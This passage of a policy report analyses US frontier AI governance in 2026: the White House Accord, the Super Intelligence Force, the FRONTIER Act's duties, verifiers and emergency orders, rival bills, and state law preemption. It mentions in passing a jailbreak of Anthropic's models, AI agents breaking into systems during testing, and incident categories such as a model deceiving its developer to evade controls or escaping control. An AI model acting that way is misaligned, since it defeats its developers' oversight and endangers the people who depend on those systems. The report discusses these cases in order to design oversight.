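These scores are still better than those for the government's handling of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June. The order had put the NSA director in charge of deciding coverage and set a period of up to 30 days, but agencies had not finished the framework for applying these provisions. Trump could raise several of the scores without Congress. If he published the definitions, gave the NSA director ten days to decide on coverage and named one office to speak for the government, the imagined company could plan most of its launch. He could also tell the Commerce Department not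 to send export control letters about models that had completed a review, unless new evidence appeared. A company could not enforce any of this in court, but it would know what officials had been told to do.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of 29 September is a one-page agreement with no legal force. Trump posted the text on social media, so any developer can read it, unlike the August framework. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. They promise four layers of control, from technical controls up to a board committee, which should back one another up. The outside auditor can catch problems that the internal team missed or chose not to report, and the directors cannot later claim that they were not told.

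Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes two of the promises. Independent auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and the companies will try to ensure their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". These promises respond to the summer's break-ins during testing. The June order mostly misses that danger because its review takes place just before launch.

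It does much less for a company trying to plan a release. The auditors will check a model against its designers' intentions, while the NSA's benchmark measures what the model can do. A model built to find software flaws might do what its designers intended and still be useful to a foreign intelligence service, so it could pass its audit and also be covered under the order. The accord does not oblige any official to accept an auditor's findings, and a good audit would not prevent an export control letter.

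### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days after the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group's charter names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. Michael wrote the memorandum that justified the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, so his role is unlikely to convince the company that the group will be neutral. The White House had not published details about the group, so accounts of the charter rely on press reports.

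The Force has 120 days to report to Trump on subjects including the risks of AI, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. If the 120 days run from the announcement on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027. At the first meeting, in mid-October, members adopted the charter and asked the President's council of science advisers to study three areas of risk, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The June order's cyber benchmark does not cover two of them, biosecurity and the control of models. Clayton said the group had also set out "a protocol and path" for making sure that companies carry out the accord.

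The charter reportedly raises the question of whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards to the government. Such a requirement would give officials evidence more regularly than in June, when they learned from Amazon about the jailbreak of Anthropic's models.

A good rule would have to be selective, because people constantly try to jailbreak popular chatbots, and a duty to report every attempt would make the serious cases hard to find. Developers would also want to know what officials might do with a report. If reporting a flaw could lead to an export control letter, a company would have reason to look less hard for flaws or to describe them as minor.

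The Force cannot create this duty itself, but it can recommend one. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the Force will consider how the government could respond better under existing powers. The Defense Production Act's power to demand information is an obvious candidate, if it is still in force when the group reports. A lasting duty would probably need a new statute.

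So far, the accord and the Force have created a second process alongside the June order. Under the order, Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead examinations of models shortly before release. Under the accord, private auditors examine companies' controls while Clayton's group follows their progress. No published rule connects the two processes, so a developer does not know whether a clean audit would shorten a government review, or whether a worrying test result would go to the auditor. Clayton is well placed to connect them because, as director of national intelligence, he heads the intelligence community, which includes the NSA. His group's report could recommend a single procedure, but developers planning a release before February will have to deal with both processes as they are.

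### Objections and replies

Critics who want stricter rules complain that nothing happens when a model does badly. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans", and Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI said companies could not be trusted to act voluntarily, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. The White House replied to the general demand for oversight in a social media post, quoted by King & Spalding, saying that it was not overseeing AI models because that would be "government overreach" and would discourage free speech and innovation.

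That reply fits the text of the order, but not the export controls that followed. Officials can respond severely to a model that alarms them, but they have no intermediate power, such as the power to require a specific repair within two weeks. An official who sees a serious flaw must either rely on persuasion or use a power that Congress designed for something else.

Other critics think the process is voluntary in name only. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, makes the point more mildly, calling the order voluntary in form but noting the substantial machinery behind it. The best evidence for the critics' view is the government's handling of GPT-5.6. The Decoder reported that after OpenAI showed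 senior officials its plan for a limited release, Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to proceed without approval from more agencies. A person familiar with the conversation told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

The same person told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Mythos and they wanted to know that its safeguards were adequate. That concern was reasonable, and they intervened before the framework existed. OpenAI said at the time that it was working with the government on a "repeatable process" for later releases, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Altman's praise for the Astra review suggests that relations have improved since, but he has good reason to be polite because OpenAI's next model will need the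 government's goodwill.

The critics on both sides can be right. A company with few government customers and no foreign users could ignore the framework with few consequences, while one that depends on federal contracts and foreign sales would find it very hard to refuse. The pressure to comply therefore depends on a company's business as well as on how dangerous its model is.

Lutnick's call also illustrates the complaint that agencies work at odds with each other. OpenAI had been dealing with two White House offices, and then heard from a cabinet secretary who was not satisfied. The framework does not obviously prevent a repeat, since several officials conduct each review and none can make commitments for the others. Representative Lori Trahan told Nolan that oversight belongs in "a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would be easier for Congress and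 the public to watch, but would still need the NSA's knowledge of how foreign governments attack American networks.

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Trahan objects that Congress has not authorised it, and Representative Josh Gottheimer has asked whether it will produce real protections or only publicity. Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term, expects the rules to develop through dialogue with the companies, and points to how the commission and the Federal Reserve handle risk. But when the commission's staff talk to a financial firm, both sides know that federal law allows the commission to inspect the firm's books and penalise it, and Clayton's group has no comparable law behind it.

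## What would a statute settle, and what would it leave open?

A statute could give federal officials the legal power over AI developers that Clayton's group lacks. The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, would settle which developers it covers, what they must publish, who may suspend a model, and for how long. It would leave open how good a model's safeguards have to be. The bill might not have stopped the export controls on Anthropic.

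### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed the June 2026 order. The 269-page draft covered school lessons on AI, workforce research and cybersecurity as well as frontier models. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire licensed auditors. In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models.

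Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but opposed passing it as written because it would displace too many state laws. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists two technology trade groups among its supporters. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the commission opposed it within hours.

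As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11 bills, and the House Science Committee approved those within its jurisdiction in July. Most of the frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two committees, Energy and Commerce first and Science second.

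The July bill differs from the discussion draft in several ways. The draft covered frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, while the bill sorts developers into tiers by revenue and spending. The draft's audit and transparency duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), but the bill has no expiry date. The draft would have made CAISI the regulator and funded it, and the bill does neither. The bill also lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model, a power Bullock does not list among the draft's main safety provisions.

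On 19 November, Trahan outlined a third version, which would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast, so the July bill is still the only version with detailed provisions to examine.

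### Who is covered, and what they must do

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous three years.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model, at or before release. Reports of serious incidents. |
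| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A public safety framework, a yearly audit, registration, and regular summaries of the risks of using its models internally |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | A licensed verifier that assesses the company at least every six months |

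A company must pass both the revenue and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on training but had not sold anything would stay in the lowest tier, so it would not have to give the government a safety framework or an audit. It would still have to report incidents, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend its work in an emergency.

The safety framework is a company's own account of how it handles catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps make a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The framework must describe which abilities the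 company considers dangerous, how it tests for them, how it decides whether to release a model, and how it protects the model's weights. The company must publish and follow the framework, and the yearly audit checks whether the company has followed it.

A company could meet such a duty with very little effort. Bullock cites xAI, which complies with California's similar law by publishing a framework that describes its safety work briefly and in general terms. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for the frameworks. A few vague pages would then no longer satisfy the law, but companies would not know the requirements until the under secretary had written them.

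Developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" after learning enough to believe that one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
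- The developer loses control of a model.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk.

According to published accounts, the jailbreak that led to the export controls on Anthropic caused no known harm and so fits none of these. Officials might still have had to learn of it from Amazon. The summer's break-ins by AI agents are harder to classify. They look like a loss of control, but the bill does not define the phrase, and a company that could have switched its agents off at any moment might argue that it never lost control of them.

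### Licensed verifiers and the failed audit

An independent verification organisation is a private auditor with a government licence. To get a licence, an applicant would send the under secretary a plan describing the benchmarks and methods it wants to use. The under secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. Very large developers would then choose a licensed verifier and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records.

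The verifier decides whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as measures good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to make that comparison. Two equally careful verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same developer if one gave heavy weight to medical research that a model might speed up and the other concentrated on the small chance of an epidemic.

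After an unfavorable assessment, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer must send the under secretary a summary of the findings with the verifier's opinion, and publish the report with any permitted redactions.

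Bullock noticed a gap at this point in the June draft. CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but it was unclear what would happen if the auditor found the company's safety measures inadequate. Trahan's office told him it might fix this. The July bill fixes part of it:

- If the company has broken its own published framework, it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues.
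- If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and he may suspend the model.
- If a verifier finds the measures inadequate but sees no imminent danger, the bill contains no express duty to carry out its recommendations.

In the last case, a company could reply on time that it disagreed, and pay nothing. The published report would still put some pressure on the company, since customers and insurers could read it, as could state attorneys general, who may opt in to receive reports and bring cases. The text leaves unclear whether a verifier's recommendation is binding.

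The bill does more about evaluator shopping. Bullock thinks that only the distant threat of a lawsuit discourages it where no agency sets standards for auditors. The bill largely removes that threat, since licensed verifiers could be sued only for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Instead, the under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and seen the developer ignore it. Verifiers would therefore have good reason to report serious problems, and some reason to report trivial ones to protect themselves.

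### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. He would start with a provisional order. Before issuing it, he would normally have to give the developer notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, but he could skip these steps if he explained in writing why the danger left no time for them. The order would have to state the restrictions, the preliminary reasons for them, the conditions for lifting them and any correction that would remove the danger.

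A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the application. He can then issue a final order, which lasts 90 days, and renew it repeatedly if he makes a new finding each time. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators risk 10 years in prison.

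Under the House bill, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. A company could therefore lose 45 days of sales before a judge looked at the evidence, and if the Secretary let the order lapse, a judge might never review it. Anthropic's October draft would require officials to persuade a judge first. The House bill's approach is better suited to a danger that unfolds within hours, but it requires more trust in one official.

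### An imagined model under the bill

Suppose Trump signed the bill on 1 March 2027. The emergency powers and the duty to report on new models would apply at once, because the bill sets no later start date for them. The under secretary's main rules would be due 180 days later, on 28 August 2027. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks, register and hire their yearly auditors by 1 March 2028. Very large developers would also have to hire a verifier, but that duty starts a year after the under secretary licenses the first one able to take a client. If that happened on 1 March 2028, they would have until 1 March 2029.

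A very large company starts training a model in June 2028 and hopes to release it on 2 April 2029. It expects to use 3 × 10^26 operations, so it knows before buying any computing time that the bill covers the model. It has already registered and paid its fee. The bill gives officials no power to refuse a complete registration.

By autumn, the company's engineers are using an early version to write software. Every three months, the company sends the under secretary a summary of the risks of this internal use. The June 2026 order would not cover this stage.

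In early 2029, the company tests the model as its framework requires and decides for itself whether to go ahead. Its verifier does not have to approve the model. But if the verifier concludes that the model's new abilities invalidate an earlier favourable assessment, it must report this to the under secretary within seven days. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment, although no provision requires the company to wait for the result.

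On 2 April, the company publishes a report on the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of its risk assessments, and releases the model on the same day. The company does not need a licence, and it does not have to wait for an official to meet a deadline. It could have announced the date months earlier. Under the bill, the main risk to that date would have been an emergency order.

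A developer would probably still have to consider the NSA's voluntary review. The bill does not repeal the June 2026 order, so officials could keep asking for 30 days of access to the model.

| Question | What the text fixes | What it leaves to rules or later decisions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule cover this model? | Public thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending | When a change to an existing model is big enough to need a new report | Good |
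| What test must it pass? | A general standard that benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Minimum requirements for frameworks, and each verifier's methods | Poor |
| Who decides, and can the company challenge the decision? | The developer decides on release. The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model, with a hearing and later a court. | How officials use powers under other laws | Good |
| How long does it take? | No waiting period before release. Emergency orders lapse after 45 or 90 days. | How often the Secretary renews a final order | Good |
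| Will the rule hold next year? | No expiry date. Only another statute can repeal it. | Yearly reviews of the framework rules, and yearly funding | Good for the duties, partial for the details |
| Do rivals face the same rule? | The same duties for every company in a tier | Whether different verifiers apply equally strict tests | Partial |

The bill scores much better than the June 2026 order. It does worst on the question that matters most for safety, because Congress would leave the pass mark to people who haven't worked it out yet. That may be unavoidable for now. If Congress wrote a numerical test into the statute in 2027, developers could plan around it, but the test might measure the wrong thing by 2029.

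### Would the bill have stopped the June export controls?

A clause in Section 8 of the bill, which seems written with June 2026 in mind, would make emergency orders the only way any federal official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Other laws would not authorize such restrictions unless they expressly referred to this section. If officials acted outside it, the developer could go directly to the federal district court in Washington.

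A licence requirement for every foreign user plainly restricts a model's release, but whether the exclusivity clause applies depends on the reason for the requirement. Lutnick reportedly cited a risk that foreign military intelligence services would use Anthropic's models. Government lawyers could argue that this was a concern about espionage and diversion, which can happen without killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property in one incident. On that argument, the clause would not apply, and the export laws would work as they did in June.

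Anthropic could reply that officials feared cyberattacks by foreign intelligence services, and that such attacks are a catastrophic risk even if officials used a different term. The clause would help Anthropic because it also covers actions that rest only "in substantial part" on such a risk. But Lutnick's letter reportedly gave no explanation, so a judge would have to infer his reasons from other evidence. The bill would probably not have prevented the directive, but it would have let Anthropic challenge it in court, which the Export Control Reform Act mostly prevents.

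Under the clause, an official who claims that a model is about to cause a disaster must follow all the steps in section 8, while one who claims a lesser or different danger can use older powers with fewer safeguards. A careful government lawyer would therefore advise officials not to call a danger "catastrophic". Congress could remove this incentive by extending the clause to any restriction based on what a model can do, but it would then have to make an exception for ordinary export cases, such as a shipment of model weights to a hostile country.

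Even if Lutnick had used section 8, Anthropic might have lost its two models for just as long. The export controls lasted 18 days, well under the 45 days that a provisional order allows without ordinary court review. But the company would have known more, because Lutnick would have had to describe the danger, list any correction that would remove it and notify Congress within three days. Bullock leaves open whether the June restriction was wise, and objects mainly that officials had to improvise with powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. Section 8 largely answers that objection in the cases it covers.

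The clause would not affect the Pentagon's supply chain designation, which rests on distrust of a vendor. The White House's request to OpenAI might count as an "action" with the purpose of limiting a release, but the bill would only make such an action unenforceable, and the request was already unenforceable.

### Rules, judges, thresholds and money

Four problems would remain even if Congress passed a well-written law. The first is the time it takes to write rules. The bill gives the under secretary 180 days for each of three sets of rules, but all of them require public notice and comment, and the under secretary would have to hire staff first. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 rules and found that they had taken about four years on average. A court can order a late agency to act, but the developers' deadlines would still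 apply in the meantime. A company might have to publish its framework in March 2028 without knowing the minimum requirements for it.

The duty to hire a verifier is even easier to delay. It begins a year after the first suitable licence is issued, and the bill sets no deadline for issuing one. An administration that disliked the duty could postpone it indefinitely by not issuing one.

Courts are another source of delay. Between 1984 and 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a doctrine known as Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although an agency keeps any discretion that Congress has clearly given it.

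The FRONTIER Act expressly tells the under secretary to define when a change to a model is substantial, so rules on that point should be fairly safe from legal challenge. Rules that rest on the bill's general power to make "any other rules reasonably necessary" to run the system of verifiers would be more exposed. An under secretary might use that power to make verifiers' recommendations binding. Bullock, discussing the same idea for the June draft, warns that courts have been sceptical of such broad readings and prefers that Congress write the power into the law. The minimum requirements for frameworks have a similar weakness. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes them as binding on developers, but the section that creates the duty and sets the fines for breaching it does not mention them.

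*Loper Bright* can also make rules more stable. Under the old doctrine, a new administration could change how its predecessor had read an unclear word, and judges would often accept both readings if they were reasonable. Now, once a court has decided what "loss of control" means, a change of President will not alter that meaning. Developers might wait years for a ruling, but they could then rely on it.

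Thresholds also grow out of date. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary must review them at least every two years and may raise them by rule, but only Congress may lower them. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the under secretary to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms, however, let developers reach the same ability with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If a company trained a model as good at hacking as Mythos with 5 × 10^25 operations, the bill would not cover the model, and the Secretary could not suspend it under section 8. Barring the under secretary from lowering the thresholds protects smaller companies from an official who wants to expand the law and makes the thresholds easier to predict, but it somewhat reduces safety.

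The last problem is that the FRONTIER Act authorises no spending. The June draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST and made it a regulator that licensed auditors and wrote rules, with $100 million a year for three years. The FRONTIER Act gives those powers to the under secretary and does not mention CAISI. Developers would pay fees, but only to cover the cost of registration. Funding for staff to read incident reports, check verifiers' methods and prepare the evidence for an emergency order would have to come from elsewhere.

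CAISI's reported $15 million is already far below the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress recommends, even without the work of a regulator. The separate House bill on CAISI would authorise more, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a spending bill, usually every year, and could provide less. A later Congress could make the FRONTIER Act ineffective without amending it, by paying for ten staff instead of two hundred.

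Bullock argues that the shortage of staff is a reason to pass a law soon. He thinks serious federal regulation of AI may become necessary within ten years, possibly within two, and that an agency cannot build the expertise for it in a few months. In his view, even a weak statute would be useful because it would get the government to start hiring. He concedes that this depends on the Commerce Department doing a decent job, and notes that Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. A weak law could also reduce the pressure for a better one, so Bullock would not accept the June draft's broad limits on the states.

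### Rival bills

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for, is narrower. According to Crowell & Moring, it would require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their AI systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. The duty is easy to understand, and an engineer could test a shutdown mechanism before launch. But as Crowell & Moring describe it, the power applies once a system has caused an incident, while the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are meant to come before the harm. A kill switch also could not shut down copies of an open model on other people's computers.

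If Congress passed both bills, two cabinet secretaries could order a model taken offline, under different tests. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause might block the Homeland Security power in a case of imminent risk, unless the AI Kill Switch Act expressly referred to that clause. Developers that complained in June about uncoordinated agencies would want Congress to resolve this conflict before passing either bill.

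Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would set up a NIST-led process to test and verify models. The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed companies for this work, so Warner's approach would make tests more uniform but depend more on federal staff. Other members prefer liability. One bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and another from Trahan, would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. Such a law would not require a new regulator, but developers would learn what counts as adequate care only as courts decided cases.

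The strictest bills would stop some work. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a Human Control Over AI Act, which would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. It would also set criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI use AI to speed up their research, so they would need to know where ordinary automation becomes prohibited self-improvement. Trahan's November outline addresses the same danger by requiring disclosure and audits, which would give Congress evidence for drawing that line later.

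Incident reporting has the widest support. It appears in the FRONTIER Act, a framework by Senator Maria Cantwell and a plan from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders. The group also wants the government to be able to halt dangerous models. Cantwell's list of reportable incidents is broader than the House bill's and includes failures of critical safeguards, so it might have covered the Anthropic jailbreak. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that disclosure and outside audits already appeal to large developers and safety advocates.

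### Prospects in December 2026

Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, and that Congress could combine the pieces of the original draft for a House vote in December. That timetable now looks very unlikely, since Trahan is rewriting the bill without his agreement. Congress is also in its lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the arrival of the new members, and has a spending deadline on 11 December. Crowell & Moring see a better chance for limits on AI chip exports. House leaders of both parties support adding these to the annual defence bill.

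Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so Trahan would have to introduce hers again. The new House will be friendlier to her bill. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has more than two dozen members. Representative-elect Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines.

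Democrats have not settled who would manage such a bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to Semafor reporting cited by Lau and colleagues. The dispute could delay a bill, because one that several committees claim can spend months in each.

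Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the Democrats have 56, so they need at least four Republicans. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and, on the November count, about 31 House Republicans. Obernolte's support would help win those votes, but he and the White House want a single national standard, and Trahan's new version would let states impose heavier burdens. That gives Trump a reason to veto it. If Trahan restored the limits on state law to win his signature, she could lose Democrats who rejected the June draft over those limits.

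The most likely compromise is a smaller law, perhaps on incident reporting and CAISI's funding, attached to a bill that Trump needs. Even if the full FRONTIER Act were signed in March 2027, verifiers might not be in place until 2029. A new President will take office on 20 January 2029, and their Commerce Secretary would hold the power to suspend models.

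## Would a federal rule replace state AI laws?

A federal statute could replace state AI laws, but an executive order could not. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would replace parts of at least three state laws. California, New York and Illinois have nearly the same requirements for frontier safety, so the complaint from companies seeking a single national rulebook that each state has different rules is only partly true in this area. Replacing these three states' laws also would not change the federal decisions that held up Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026.

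### Three state laws compared

California's S.B. 53 came first, and New York and Illinois borrowed from it. New York's legislature had passed a different bill, the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), lawmakers then amended it to align with California's law. They dropped a requirement for outside evaluations, which CSIS says had met fierce opposition. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that they also adopted California's definition of a covered model. Illinois followed in July 2026 with S.B. 315, whose core duties closely track those of the other two states, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

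| | California (S.B. 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (S.B. 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties? | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if they earn over $500 million a year | The same models and the same revenue | Frontier developers that earned over $500 million in the previous year |
| Published safety framework | Required, with yearly updates | Required | Required from 2028 |
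| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks |
| Outside audit | Optional. The developer discloses whether it used outside evaluators. | Optional, with the same disclosure | Required every year from 2028 |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, except for frameworks and audits |

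These duties do not conflict with one another. A large developer could satisfy the main requirements of all three laws by publishing a framework, reporting serious incidents within 72 hours (or 24 where lives are at risk) and hiring an auditor once a year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, since these developers operate in all three states.

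The company would still have some duplicate work. In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. Illinois requires them to go to its emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Lawyers would also need to check whether each state's definition of an incident covers the event. For a company with over $500 million in revenue, this is more a nuisance than an obstacle. None of the laws makes it wait for a state's permission to release a model. Their thresholds and start dates are public, so a developer can predict California's requirements on those points more easily than the National Security Agency's.

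The complaint about a patchwork is stronger for AI laws in general. The technology trade association CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 were enacted. Most large developers also sell chatbots and other products that these wider laws affect. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gives the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Companies cannot resolve that kind of conflict with extra paperwork.

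State frontier safety laws could also come to differ more. CSIS notes that a pending Michigan bill would require third-party evaluations, while one in Massachusetts would not. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November 2026, and Lau and colleagues think states may act faster than Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) reports that Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, warned at a panel in May that preemption (federal law overriding state law) becomes harder the longer Congress waits.

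### What the President tried without Congress

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause places the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. An agency rule can also displace state law if Congress gave the agency the power to write it. An executive order issued without power from Congress binds only federal officials. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court considered a memorandum in which President George W. Bush told state courts to give effect to an international judgment. The Court held that the memorandum could not override Texas's limits on repeated challenges to a conviction.

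Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, therefore does not void any state law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the order's stated aim is one "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of 50 "discordant" ones. The order directs federal officials to pursue this aim by pressuring states through the courts, federal funding and agency statements.

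The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It can argue that a state law burdens commerce between states so heavily that it violates the Constitution. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The task force can also argue that a state law conflicts with federal law, but Congress has passed no frontier safety statute that S.B. 53 could conflict with.

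Under Trump's executive order, states with "onerous" AI laws lose access to a federal broadband programme's non-deployment funds, meaning money not needed for building networks. The threat can work without a lawsuit, because a governor may prefer the money to the law. But New York Governor Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and Illinois passed its law the following summer.

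The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, took up the third approach on 1 July 2026, when it voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

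A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law and does not bind a court. Since *Loper Bright*, judges have had even less reason to defer to such a reading. The FTC's theory would also be easier to apply to laws about AI's effects on consumers than to frontier safety laws. A company that publishes its safety plan in California does not obviously break any federal consumer rule.

The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which might have led to the first important ruling. But before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". In late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a ruling before Congress passed a statute.

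The administration has also lobbied state legislators directly. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, proposed a bill to make large frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration may have weakened or stopped some state laws this way, but it has not displaced any. A legislature can still pass the same bill the next year, and Fiefia plans to bring his back.

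### From a moratorium to a ceiling

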